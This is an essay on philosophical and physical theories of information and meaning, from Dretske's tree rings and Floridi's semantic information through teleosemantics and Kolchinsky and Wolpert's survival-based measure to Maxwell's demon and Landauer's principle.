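Dretske's instruments are reliable only under certain conditions. A voltmeter's spring could break, or a prankster could tamper with the wires. Dretske replied that if every conceivable failure counted, no instrument would carry any information, so one has to treat some conditions as fixed. He admitted "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding which ones. He compared this with calling a refrigerator empty although it contains air and dust.

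Tree rings raise the same difficulty. Forty rings on a stump may show that the tree lived forty years if it was an oak in a place with cold winters. But many tropical trees do not form one ring a year, and a drought can produce an extra ring. The correlation between rings and years therefore depends on the reference class, the group of trees we compare the stump with, and the stump belongs to many such groups.

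Background assumptions can reverse what an observation supports. Scarantino cites an example by the statistician I. J. Good, in which a birdwatcher knows that she is in one of two worlds. The first has 100 crows, all black. The second has 1,000 black crows and one white crow. Both also have a million other birds. She is about ten times as likely to see a black crow in the second world, so seeing one is evidence against the claim that all crows are black. If she initially thought the two worlds equally likely, the probability of the claim falls from 50% to about 9%. Under more ordinary assumptions, the same crow would be evidence for the claim.

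Information can be relative to something without being in an observer's mind. A train has one speed relative to the track and another relative to a second train, whether or not anyone observes it. Similarly, how often oaks in cold climates with forty rings are forty years old is a fact about oaks. But Dretske can't say that the world alone determines which piece of information is a signal's content, because that also depends on which possibilities count.

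Tree rings also show the difference between correlation and meaning. Suppose someone nails a sign reading "This tree lived for sixty years" to the stump of a tree that lived for forty. The sign has a meaning, but because it is false, it carries no information about the tree's age in Dretske's sense. The rings do carry that information, though they aren't words in any language. Dretske adds that the rings of two identical stumps carry different information, because each set is about its own tree. So the pattern alone doesn't determine the information. A plastic model of the stump would also have forty rings, but they wouldn't record forty years of growth.

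As Proust objected, Searle's definition assumes from the start that the rings contain no information without a thinker to read them. One could make a similar objection to Dretske's definition, which assumes that they do, so the definitions can't settle who is right. Dretske's best reason for preferring his is that it might help explain how minds arise from things without minds. That reason is only as good as his account of how correlation could turn into meaning.

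### The possibility of error

Information in Dretske's sense can't be false, so he had to explain how beliefs, which he thought were built from information, could be. He began with maps, where a patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. If a careless mapmaker puts a blue patch where there is dry land, the patch still means water, so the map is wrong.

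People give the ink this role. Dretske suggested that brain states, which nobody assigns a role, acquire theirs through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her mistakes, until some state in her brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", the same state has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and she has a false belief.

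It is not clear that learning can do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Small dogs sometimes set off the brain state that cats usually set off, so we need a reason to say that the state means "cat" and not "cat or small dog". If it means "cat or small dog", a person who takes a small dog for a cat hasn't made a mistake. Dretske can answer that the person learned the state from cats. But if the teacher had brought in a small dog during the lessons, it might have set off the state too, in which case the state never responded to cats alone.

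The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a different solution. He argued that dogs set off the "cat" state only because cats do, whereas cats would set it off even if dogs never did. Others appeal to natural selection. All these proposals try to explain error without an interpreter. If they all fail, it doesn't follow that the match between tree rings and years needs an interpreter, but Dretske would lose his explanation of how meaning develops from such matches.

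### The content of a sentence

The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap had approached the problem from the other end in 1952. They started with sentences that already have meanings and asked how much content each one has. Their idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, was that a sentence has more content the more possibilities it rules out. They gave two measures, where p is the probability of the sentence before any evidence comes in:

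cont = 1 − p

inf = −log₂ p

They worked with a simple formal language, but the four shells can illustrate the method if each position of the peanut has a probability of 1/4.

| Sentence | p | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peanut is under one of the four shells | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The peanut is not under shell 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
| The peanut is under shell 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| The peanut is under shell 4 and not under shell 4 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

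Neither formula includes a receiver. "The peanut is under shell 4" has 2 bits of content even for someone who has already looked under two shells and needs only 1 more bit to find the peanut. Bar-Hillel and Carnap distinguished this measure from the amount of psychological information a sentence has for a particular person. A truth of logic scores 0 by their measure, though it may be new to someone who hasn't worked it out.

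The formulas depend on a language. If a language had only two descriptions of the peanut's location, "under shell 4" and "elsewhere", and assigned them equal probability, the same sentence would have 1 bit of content instead of 2. The measure doesn't require a listener, but somebody has to choose, or at least specify, the language.

A stranger result is that a contradiction has the most content, because it rules out every possibility. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this. They did not require semantic information to be true, and described a contradiction as "too informative to be true". Other theorists have assigned contradictions a value of zero or left them out of the calculation.

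Floridi responded by requiring information to be true. He measures how informative a sentence is by the formula 1 − θ², where θ is its distance from an exact description of the situation. An exact description has a θ of 0 and scores 1. A sentence that is true whatever happens has a θ of 1, a contradiction has a θ of −1, and both score 0. Between these extremes, a false sentence can score higher than a true one. If exactly 200 people come to an event, it would have been more useful to tell the caterer that 201 were coming than that between 100 and 200 were, but only the second statement is information by Floridi's standard.

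### Hieroglyphs and their writers

Floridi's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from the general definition of information, under which information is one or more data that are well-formed and meaningful. A datum is a difference, such as a black dot on a white page or a high voltage next to a low one. Data are well-formed if they follow the rules of some code or language. The dead-language letter qualifies if its signs follow the rules of the script and have meanings in the lost language. *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (Floridi, 2005) adds that information must be true, so if the letter reports a flood that never happened, the report is only "pseudo-information".

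The definition leaves open whether anyone can understand the data. Floridi calls this genetic neutrality, the thesis that data can have a meaning independently of any "informee", or receiver. His example is the hieroglyphs that nobody could read until scholars had the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Egyptian and Greek.

However, people wrote the hieroglyphs, so the example shows at most that a text can keep its meaning without a present reader. Searle could agree that the meaning was derived from the minds of ancient Egyptians. A modern scholar could invent a key that turned the same signs into a recipe. The key worked out from the Rosetta Stone is better because it matches how the Egyptians used the signs, so the correct reading still depends on people.

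Floridi calls his thesis weak and doesn't claim the stronger one he attributes to Dretske, that data can also have a meaning without an intelligent producer. Tree rings are the usual example for the stronger thesis, since nobody wrote them. But the two theses involve different kinds of meaning. Forty rings mean forty years in the way smoke means fire, and smoke can't mean fire if there is no fire. The hieroglyph for water, however, means water even in a false sentence. If the wind carved the same shape into a cliff, the marks would carry information about the wind, but Dretske's theory gives no reason to think they would mean water.

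The encyclopedia entry calls the information in tree rings "environmental", which it defines as information "relative to an observer". Two systems must be coupled so that the state of one correlates with the state of the other, and the first then carries information about the second for an "information agent". This may concede less of what Dretske wanted to defend than it seems to, because the agent doesn't have to be a mind. The entry accepts that plants and photocells can use environmental information. The definition also introduces the correlation before the agent, and nothing in the entry suggests that the agent creates it.

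Floridi took a firmer position in later work. In *Perception and Testimony as Data Providers* (2014), he wrote that there are "no signals (let alone information) in the wild". He argued that the world contains physical differences and patterns, but that these become signals only through the interaction between a system and some kind of agent. His example of an agent at the simplest stage is a sunflower, which has a boundary with its surroundings and responds to what crosses that boundary.

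Dretske and Floridi would describe a lifeless planet differently. If floods left layers of mud there, Dretske would say the layers carried information about the floods, while Floridi would say they contained patterns that some agent could have used as information. The two philosophers could still agree on how many layers there were and which flood had left each one.

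## The view that meaning needs a user, but not an intelligent one

A third position lies between Searle's and Dretske's. Its supporters agree with Dretske that correlations exist without minds, but they don't think a correlation means anything by itself. They argue that it means something to a system whose functioning or survival depends on it. That system is the interpreter, and it need not be conscious or intelligent.

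A bacterium can therefore be an interpreter. Food molecules attach to receptors on its surface. It swims straight while the number of attached molecules rises, and when the number falls, it tumbles and heads off in a random direction. The state of its receptors correlates with the direction of the food, and without that correlation the bacterium would be more likely to starve. Layers of mud on a lifeless planet may correlate just as well with past floods, but nothing there depends on the correlation.

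This position avoids the regress of interpreters. A bacterium interprets the state of its receptors by changing how it swims, so it doesn't also have to read them. Lerchner also starts from metabolism but adds that the organism must have experiences.

The letter in a dead language still correlates with the keys its author pressed, but if no living thing depends on that correlation, the letter no longer means anything to anyone.

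### Bateson, Millikan and Rovelli

In a 1970 lecture, the English anthropologist Gregory Bateson called the basic unit of information "a difference which makes a difference". He pointed out that a letter someone never writes can get an angry reply. The missing letter supplies no energy, so all the energy for the reply comes from the person who expected it. Bateson's phrase is too broad to define meaning, however. When one stone rolls into another, its speed makes a difference to where the second stone ends up, but few people would say that the speed means anything to that stone.

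The American philosopher Ruth Millikan limited the relevant effects to those that natural selection has favored. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, she defined a thing's function by its history. The function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and have offspring with hearts. She applied the same idea to signs, which have a producer that makes them and a consumer that responds to them.

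David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates this view with monkeys that have three alarm calls. They run up trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down for the snake call. Papineau holds that each call is true when the response to it would help the listener survive. The meaning comes from what listeners do, so the caller doesn't need to think about leopards.

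Millikan also requires producers and consumers to have evolved to cooperate. *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2022) objects that many animal signals involve no such cooperation. A bat that hunts frogs by their mating calls, for example, uses the calls against the frogs' interests. The paper argues that consumers alone determine what a signal represents.

If meaning is defined by history, a signal can be wrong. A leopard call means "leopard" even when no leopard is near, because leopards explain why monkeys evolved to respond to it. But history sometimes fits more than one meaning, so Dretske's disjunction problem returns. A frog flicks out its tongue at any small dark spot that crosses its view. Frogs evolved this response because such spots were usually flies, so the state of the frog's eye might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark thing".

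In *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, the physicist Rovelli (2016) began with a physical measure of information, which compares the number of joint states two systems could have if they were unrelated with the number that physics allows. Each end of a compass needle can be a north or a south pole, which would give four combinations, but the ends must differ, so only two are possible. Each end therefore has log₂ 4 − log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information about the other. Rovelli thought "correlation" would be a better name for this, since it involves no meaning and exists everywhere.

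He then called a correlation directly meaningful for an organism if erasing it would change the organism's chance of dying. The size of that change is the correlation's "significance". Suppose a bacterium that senses which side its food is on has a 10% chance of starving, and one that swims at random has a 50% chance. The significance is then 0.4. If food is plentiful, the significance is 0, but Rovelli still counted the correlation as indirectly meaningful, because it could help the bacterium in another situation. He needed this extension because reading a newspaper rarely affects whether someone survives. He claimed only to have found the first link in a chain from physics to human meaning, with brains, language and society still to be added.

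### Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory

Rovelli took his definition from a 2016 conference talk by two researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, who later developed it into a full theory. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to keep existing. They wanted a definition that would apply to any physical system, including artificial cells and robots that never went through natural selection. They therefore rejected Millikan's appeal to history and looked only at what a system does from now on. The amount of semantic information comes from the following procedure:

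1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and specify how likely each combination of their starting states is.
2. Choose a period of time, τ, and let both run until it ends. Then calculate the system's viability, which is the negative of its Shannon entropy: V = Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state the system might be in.
3. Go back to the start and scramble the correlations between system and environment, leaving everything else the same. Run both forward again and see how far viability falls.
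4. Repeat this with partial scramblings, which destroy some correlations and keep others. Find the one that keeps the fewest bits of mutual information without changing the system's viability. Those bits are its semantic information.

Entropy can serve as a proxy for survival because far more of an organism's possible states are dead than alive. By one estimate that Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to 1. If a system's entropy is high, its probability is spread over so many states that very little of it can fall on the living ones.

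Swapping rocks between fields would scramble their correlations with their surroundings, but about as many would crumble within a year as before, so a rock gains almost nothing from those correlations. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy from warm water, but it would last about as long over a different patch of equally warm ocean. By contrast, birds that remember where they hid their food would search in the wrong places if they were moved to another forest, and more of them would starve.

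Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the results to define three further quantities:

- The value of information is the system's viability in the normal case minus its viability when all the correlations have been scrambled.
- Semantic efficiency is the system's semantic information divided by all the mutual information it has about its environment.
- The semantic content of a state is the probability that the state gives to each condition of the environment, after the scrambling that removes every correlation that doesn't matter.

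Their example is a simulated animal in a row of five places. It starts in place 3, and its food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The animal knows where the food is and moves toward it at each step. It eats when it is in the same place as the food or next to it. If it goes too long without eating, it dies.

The animal has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food. But it can eat immediately if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, so confusing those places does no harm. It only needs to know whether the food is in place 1, in place 5 or somewhere in between. The probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which give an entropy of 1.37 bits. The animal therefore has 1.37 bits of semantic information and a semantic efficiency of about 0.6. The state that sends it to place 1 has the content "food in place 1". The state that sends it to place 2 has vaguer content, which gives places 2,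 3 and 4 a probability of 1/3 each.

After five steps, the value of the information is about 22.1 bits. It is this large because some animals with scrambled information starve, and the simulation assigns death an entropy of 100 bits. Changing that entropy would change the value of the information, but not the 1.37 bits that the animal needs.

These calculations concern information a system has at the start, like the bird's memory. A bacterium gets most of its information over time. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the transfer entropy, which measures how much the environment's present state reveals about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state reveals.

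### The benefit and the cost of a bit

An organism needs free energy, meaning energy that can do work, to keep its entropy low. Lowering its entropy by one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's assumptions, acquiring one bit of mutual information takes at least that much work. They compare this work with the benefit of the information.

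Suppose a hamburger with a million joules of free energy is in one of two places, and an animal has time to visit only one. An animal that knows the right place always gets the hamburger, while one that guesses misses it half the time and so loses 500,000 joules on average. In principle, that much energy could lower the animal's entropy by about 1.7 × 10²⁶ bits, so the benefit of the one bit that gives the hamburger's location is far greater than the minimum energy it requires.

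They call the ratio of benefit to cost the thermodynamic multiplier. It is the value of the information divided by the mutual information, or 22.1/2.32 ≈ 9.5 for the animal in the row. An animal that also had 1,000 irrelevant bits about its surroundings would get no extra food, but its multiplier would be far lower.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't claim that an organism uses only the minimum energy. It may use more, or something in its environment may supply the energy. They also ignore any energy of interaction between the organism and its environment. The minimum is the same for a bit about the hamburger's location as for a bit about the color of its wrapper, and the bits differ only in what the animal can gain from them. Their argument therefore doesn't make meaning a source of heat.

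### A test on simulated foragers

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, 2023) applied the theory to a more realistic simulation. A forager moves at a constant speed across a large square containing about 1,000 pieces of food. It burns fuel all the time and dies when it runs out. It collects any food within 1 unit and senses food up to 4 units away. When it senses a piece, it turns toward it and keeps going in that direction until it collects something.

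The researchers scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. At a noise level of η, which runs from 0 to 1, the sensor's direction reading is off by a random angle of up to 180η degrees to either side. The sensor provides log₂(1/η) bits each time it detects food. The team tried 200 noise levels and ran 10,000 simulations at each, starting every forager with half a tank. They measured viability by the forager's average lifetime instead of by negative entropy.

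Small errors barely shortened the foragers' lifetimes, but lifetimes fell steeply once the noise passed a level the team calls the semantic threshold. The threshold's position follows from geometry. A forager heading for food 4 units away can be off course by up to 14.5 degrees and still pass within 1 unit of it. This corresponds to a noise level of about 0.08, or 3.6 bits per detection. A forager that gets more than 3.6 bits can lose the excess with little effect, but one that gets less sometimes misses its food.

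On the safe side of the threshold, runs averaged about 750 time steps, as long as 15 full tanks would last. With a sensor that pointed in random directions, the team's formula gave an expected lifetime of only about 40 steps. The threshold did not move when the researchers changed the forager's speed or had it search by random walks or other patterns.

The study shows that researchers can apply the theory to a system with many moving parts, but only if they relax its definition. Even small errors make a forager travel slightly farther, which affects its lifetime. Requiring viability to stay exactly the same would therefore rule out all noise, and a perfect sensor provides infinitely many bits. The 3.6 bits also depend on the kind of noise. Foragers can tolerate larger errors when food is nearby than when it is 4 units away, so noise that varied with distance could keep them alive with fewer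 bits. An engineer could also have worked out the 14.5 degrees without mentioning meaning. The simulation measures how much accuracy the forager needs, but whether that amounts to meaning is a separate question.

### Later applications and rivals

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, thought the forager model was too simple for a bacterium because it assumed that the animal always knew where the nearest food was. They simulated a bacterium on a grid that can only count the food particles in its own and neighboring squares, and must follow a moving food source. It starves after 20 steps without food. How much information it could use to improve its chances of survival depended heavily on the conditions. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), a report summarizing a talk on this work, adds that the bacterium didn't need to maximize its mutual information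 with the environment to have the best chance of survival.

Engineers have adapted the theory to systems that don't maintain themselves. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* replaces survival with the completion of a set task, such as releasing a toxin near a cancer cell, because the artificial cells researchers can build so far aren't alive. Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025), in *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, replace survival with a drug's therapeutic effect on a cancer cell. These may be useful tools, but the designers set the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert had criticized earlier theories for this, because information that serves a goal set from outside has meaning for the person who set it and not for the system.

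Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, argue that using semantic information helps distinguish living things. They report thresholds like the foragers' in other simulations, including Daisyworld, a model planet whose daisies regulate its temperature. In one of the laboratory tests they propose, self-copying molecules would grow in a reactor under changing light, with weak green light favoring some molecules and strong orange light favoring others. If the mixture retained a trace of recent conditions, and conditions tended to persist, that trace should make the population grow faster, and something much simpler than a cell would then contain useful information.

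Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, measures usefulness differently, counting only the information in a system's memory that helps it predict or control what matters to its survival or goals. In one example, three artificial agents see two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is noise. The first agent learns the rule and stores 1 bit, the second memorizes every combination and stores 2, and the third memorizes only the noise. The first two have 1 useful bit each and the third has none. But when Djordjevic tested the agents in environments with more noise, the first succeeded in all of them and the second in only 54%. So the number of useful bits doesn't fully predict how well an agent will do.

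*Agentic Information Theory* (2025) defines semantic information without reference to survival. It proves that the average semantic information in a process equals the process's statistical complexity, a measure of how much of the past one has to remember to predict the future as well as possible. On that definition, a process can contain a lot of semantic information even if nothing depends on it.

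### The genetic code

Living cells seem to read a code without having a mind. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into a strand of RNA, which has four kinds of chemical unit, and reads the units in groups of three. Transfer RNA molecules pair with these triplets and bring the matching amino acids, which the cell adds to the growing protein. Three of the 64 possible triplets normally end the protein. The rest specify 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one triplet.

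Enzymes determine which triplet goes with which amino acid by attaching each amino acid to its transfer RNA beforehand. The triplet doesn't attract the amino acid directly. In 1962 biochemists changed one amino acid into another after an enzyme had attached it, and the protein-making machinery inserted the altered amino acid where the original should have gone. A triplet's effect can also depend on where it is. In the main part of a human cell, UGA ends a protein, but in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, it adds the amino acid tryptophan.

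This is an example of a pattern whose reading depends on the reader, although the reader is only a set of molecules. Like the animal that doesn't need to distinguish places 2, 3 and 4, the cell can use different triplets to get the same protein sequence. If all 64 triplets were equally common, a triplet would have 6 bits of entropy, but only about 4.2 bits would affect the sequence. The rest can still affect how fast the cell makes the protein.

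Rovelli suggests two features that separate signals like these from ordinary causes. The first is that something else could carry the signal without changing the process much. A phone could vibrate instead of ringing, for example, and Rovelli says one can imagine life with the meanings of two letters of the genetic code swapped. The second is that the signal correlates with something, and breaking that correlation could harm the organism.

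Some philosophers of biology, including Sahotra Sarkar, have argued that "information" is a metaphor in genetics. On this view, molecules simply bind to each other, and people who call this a code are interpreting it. A chemist could describe every step without using the words "code", "read" or "stop". The letters A, C, G and U are also human labels.

Cells group base triplets by the amino acid they lead to, whatever anyone calls them. Six different triplets lead to leucine, and they did so before there were people. This counts against Lerchner's claim that only an agent with concepts can treat different physical states as interchangeable. It is harder to show that the triplets mean anything. If a mutation changes a triplet, the chemistry works just as it did before, and the result is an error only if the gene was supposed to make a particular protein. Millikan would say that natural selection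 determines what the gene was supposed to make. Someone who rejects that answer can still accept that cells have a fixed scheme for turning triplets into amino acids, and call it a code in that limited sense.

### Who chooses the system

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory has no place for an interpreter with a mind, but a scientist has to make several choices before it gives a number. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the division into system and environment, the period of time and the starting probabilities are generally "subjective" choices. The animal in the row of five places shows how much the starting probabilities can matter:

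| Where the food might be | Information the animal has, in bits | Semantic information, in bits | Semantic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five places | 2.32 | 1.37 | 0.6 |
| Place 1 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Place 2, 3 or 4 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |

The animal is the same in each row and follows the same rules. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) makes a similar objection to a related measure of living systems. It argues that an organism's flexibility is a feature of how the organism interacts with its environment, so a measure of flexibility shouldn't depend on which states someone happened to observe.

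The period of time matters too, because a bird's memory of its hidden food makes no difference to its survival over a second but may be decisive over a winter. The boundary of the system can also be unclear. For example, a person with diabetes may wear a device that measures her blood sugar and supplies insulin. The device's measurements are information that the environment has about her if the device is part of her environment, or information that one part of the system has about another if it is part of the system.

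These choices don't make the results a matter of opinion. Once someone has specified the animal, the period and the probabilities, the semantic information is 1.37 bits whether or not anyone calculates it. The probabilities can also describe how often food actually appears in each place. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could make these choices from the physics by looking for the boundaries, periods and probabilities that give the most semantic information. Systems that stand out in this search would count as agents. This is a promising answer, but they leave open which quantity to maximize, and maximizing different quantities could identify different agents.

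The researchers disagree about whether viability is also a choice. In 2018 Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote that it is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system", though they hoped to derive it objectively one day. Bartlett and colleagues, again including Kolchinsky, write that it emerges from how an agent and its environment behave and is not imposed from outside. The earlier statement fits the published studies better, since they have measured viability by negative entropy, average lifetime and the share of bacteria still alive. These measures can give different results. A bacterium that froze solid would have low entropy but wouldn't be growing or feeding. Djordjevic accepts that physics alone doesn't supply the standard of viability.

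Rovelli raised a more basic doubt about his own definition. A correlation concerns what could happen, not only what does. Two things that are both red aren't correlated unless they could have had other colors and would still have matched. Rovelli thinks physics is full of such possibilities, and made the same point about information and meaning in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024). But in 2016 he admitted that people may be imposing these possibilities on the world. If so, all of physics would depend on an observer, not just the theory of meaning.

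### Whether survival is enough for meaning

In *Does purely physical information have meaning?*, Krzanowski (2020) objects that Rovelli connects physics to meaning only by broadening the definition of "meaning". He argues that if every useful response to the environment involves meaning, plants and single cells have it too, and the concept becomes trivial. He accepts that physical information exists without anyone to sense it, but holds that only an agent capable of thought can give it meaning.

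The objection is partly about words. Rovelli doesn't claim that a bacterium understands anything, and he could call its correlations "useful" without changing his theory. But the word "meaning" matters if the theory is supposed to explain what a letter means. A love letter and an invoice have different meanings even if neither affects how long the reader lives, yet by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure both might contain no semantic information. The measure also fails to distinguish some things that a person can tell apart. Someone who knows that her bread is on the left shelf knows something definite, even if she could easily reach both shelves. Rovelli's indirect meaning would cover these cases, but it hardly separates meaningful correlations from others, because almost any correlation might one day help someone learn something useful.

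Searle had a different objection to theories of this kind, which was that functions are observer-relative. The heart does pump blood, but in his view calling this its function assumes that survival is good, and nature contains no such values. A defender can answer that the theory needs no values, because bacteria that lose track of their food die more often whether or not anyone cares. This answer works for usefulness, but it doesn't explain why survival, rather than some other outcome such as the bacterium's color, should determine what a state is about. One could calculate the effect of scrambling on any outcome.

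A call can also be useful without being true. Suppose a monkey mistakenly gives the leopard call when there is no leopard, and the others are saved because they run into the trees just before a flood. On Papineau's rule, a call is true when the response to it suits the circumstances, so this call would count as true, because climbing a tree suits a flood. The rule needs Millikan's appeal to evolutionary history to exclude this case, since monkeys evolved the response because of leopards, not floods.

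Kolchinsky and Wolpert can't appeal to history. They call a system's information "mistaken" when its value is negative, and illustrate negative value with a version of their animal that moves away from its food. This animal also has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but their value is about −13.7 bits, because it would live longer if it knew less. Yet the animal has perfectly accurate information about where its food is, and only acts wrongly on it. Their definition therefore identifies harmful information, which isn't the same as false information.

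Looking only at the present causes another difficulty. Suppose a bird that remembers where it hid its food breaks both wings. It will starve whether or not anyone scrambles its memory, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure the memory no longer has semantic information. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* argues that theories that ignore history fail in cases like this, where something can't perform its function. On her account, the memory still represents the hiding place, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

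But basing meaning on history also has a drawback. If chemists assembled an exact copy of a living bacterium, it would find food as well as the original did. On Millikan's account, its receptors would have no function at first and their states would mean nothing, because the copy has no ancestors. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* tries to combine the approaches by putting Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure back into an evolutionary setting. That might explain error better, but it would give up their aim of a theory that applies to any physical system, whatever its origin.

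## The view that information is physical, because erasing it costs energy

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's minimum of kT ln 2 for lowering an organism's entropy by one bit comes from the physics of heat engines and computers. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, reasoned from this minimum that if erasing a bit always releases heat, even when nobody can read the bit, then information seems to belong to the physical world, as energy does. The argument grew out of the puzzle of Maxwell's demon, and more than a century passed before most physicists agreed on which of the demon's actions must release heat.

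### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In 1871 Maxwell imagined his demon sorting molecules at a small hole between two vessels of air that start at the same temperature. Once the demon had made one vessel hotter than the other, the difference could run a steam engine without fuel, as Bennett (1987) points out in *Demons, Engines and the Second Law*. Maxwell suggested that people can't do this because they can't see and handle single molecules, but that doesn't settle whether a being with sharper senses could.

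A simple mechanism can't take the demon's place. Bennett gives the example of a tiny trapdoor on a spring, which opens when a molecule hits it from the right and shuts when one hits it from the left. The door is meant to collect molecules on the left, but its spring has to be weak enough for one molecule to push it open, so collisions soon make the door swing at random. Smoluchowski explained in 1912 that it would then let molecules out as often as it let them in. An intelligent operator might do better, because it could observe the molecules before moving the door.

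Szilard's engine reduces this looking to a single fact, which half of a cylinder a molecule is in. Bennett describes a version with a piston at each end of the cylinder, which works in six steps:

1. Slide a thin partition into the middle of the cylinder, trapping the molecule on one side.
2. Find out which side the molecule is on, and record "left" or "right" in a blank memory.
3. Push in the piston on the empty side until it touches the partition. This takes no work, because nothing resists the piston.
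4. Remove the partition.
5. Let the molecule push the piston back to its original position, which can lift a weight. The molecule makes up the energy it loses by taking heat from its surroundings.
6. Reset the memory to blank.

One can calculate the work from the gas law. A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so expanding from half the cylinder to the whole of it yields

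W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

with the integral running from half the volume to the full volume. An operator who didn't know the molecule's side wouldn't know which piston to push. One bit of knowledge therefore seems to be worth kT ln 2 of work. If no other step had a cost, the engine could go on turning heat from a single bath into work, which is impossible under the second law. Physicists who trusted the law looked for a cost of at least the same size somewhere in the cycle.

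### From measurement to erasure

In *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System*, Szilard (1929) assigned the cost to measurement. By measurement he meant any process that makes one quantity match another, then holds the first fixed while the second keeps changing. In his engine, the lever that steers the piston comes to match the molecule's position and stays put while the molecule moves. Such a process needs some form of memory, but it doesn't need a mind. Szilard calculated that measurement must produce an average of k ln 2 of entropy if the second law holds, then checked the figure against a lifeless measuring device.

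Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor later offered a physical reason why the demon must produce entropy. To see the molecule, the demon has to shine light on it. In a vessel at a uniform temperature, everything glows equally, so the demon needs a photon with enough energy to stand out from the glow. Using up that photon produces the missing entropy. But as Landauer (1991) objected in *Information is Physical*, neither asked whether light was the least wasteful way to find a molecule.

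Landauer came to the subject from computers. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he recalled that in the 1950s it was natural to associate an energy of about kT with every logical step, since a signal has to stand out from thermal noise. People tended to assume that the computer had to lose this energy as heat. Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) that the unavoidable loss comes from operations that discard information.

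Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two hollows separated by a hump, where the left hollow stands for 0 and the right one for 1. A computer that resets the bit to 1 must leave the particle on the right, and it normally applies the same force wherever the particle started. Landauer showed that this can't work without friction. Without friction, the process could be run backwards, and a particle starting at rest on the right would have to end up sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. But the laws of mechanics allow only one outcome from one starting state. With friction, a long push to the right followed by a gradual release leaves the particle on the right wherever it started, and the friction produces heat.

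Bennett applied this idea to the demon in 1982, and Oliver Penrose had independently reached a similar conclusion. Before the engine measures the molecule's position, the memory is blank and the molecule may be on the left or the right. There are still two possibilities afterwards, because the memory now matches the molecule. Since no possibilities have merged, the measurement is reversible in principle and need not produce any entropy. The expansion then takes kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings and leaves the memory equally likely to record left or right. Resetting the memory returns at least as much heat to the surroundings, so the engine produces no net work over a full cycle.

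Szilard might not have disagreed. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, found that most of the 1929 paper attributes the entropy increase to measurement, but in its detailed calculation the entropy rises when the device resets. Bennett suggests that Szilard cared more about showing that entropy must increase somewhere in the cycle than about where it does.

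### How the bound follows from the second law

The usual derivation concerns one random bit and makes five assumptions:

1. The two states of the memory have the same energy, and the memory's atoms are equally disordered in both. Only the value of the bit distinguishes them.
2. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and nothing else holds a copy of it. By Gibbs's formula, its value then contributes −k(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = k ln 2 to the memory's entropy.
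3. The reset leaves the memory in state 1 whatever state it was in. The value is now certain and contributes nothing, so the memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
4. The second law applies to this entropy. The total can't fall on average, so the entropy of something else must rise by at least k ln 2.
5. That something else is a heat bath at a constant temperature T. Its entropy rises by the heat it absorbs, Q, divided by T.

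It follows that Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

Q ≥ kT ln 2

The last assumption matters least. Bennett notes that the entropy could go into disordering some other material, so the reset need not heat anything. The fourth matters most, because it treats uncertainty about a bit as the same kind of quantity as the entropy in a steam engine, and critics such as the philosopher John Norton reject this. Landauer was cautious in 1961, writing that he could show the minimum "or at least very strongly suggest" it. Bennett grants that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, so it can't prove that no demon could break that law, but it does identify the step at which Szilard's engine fails.

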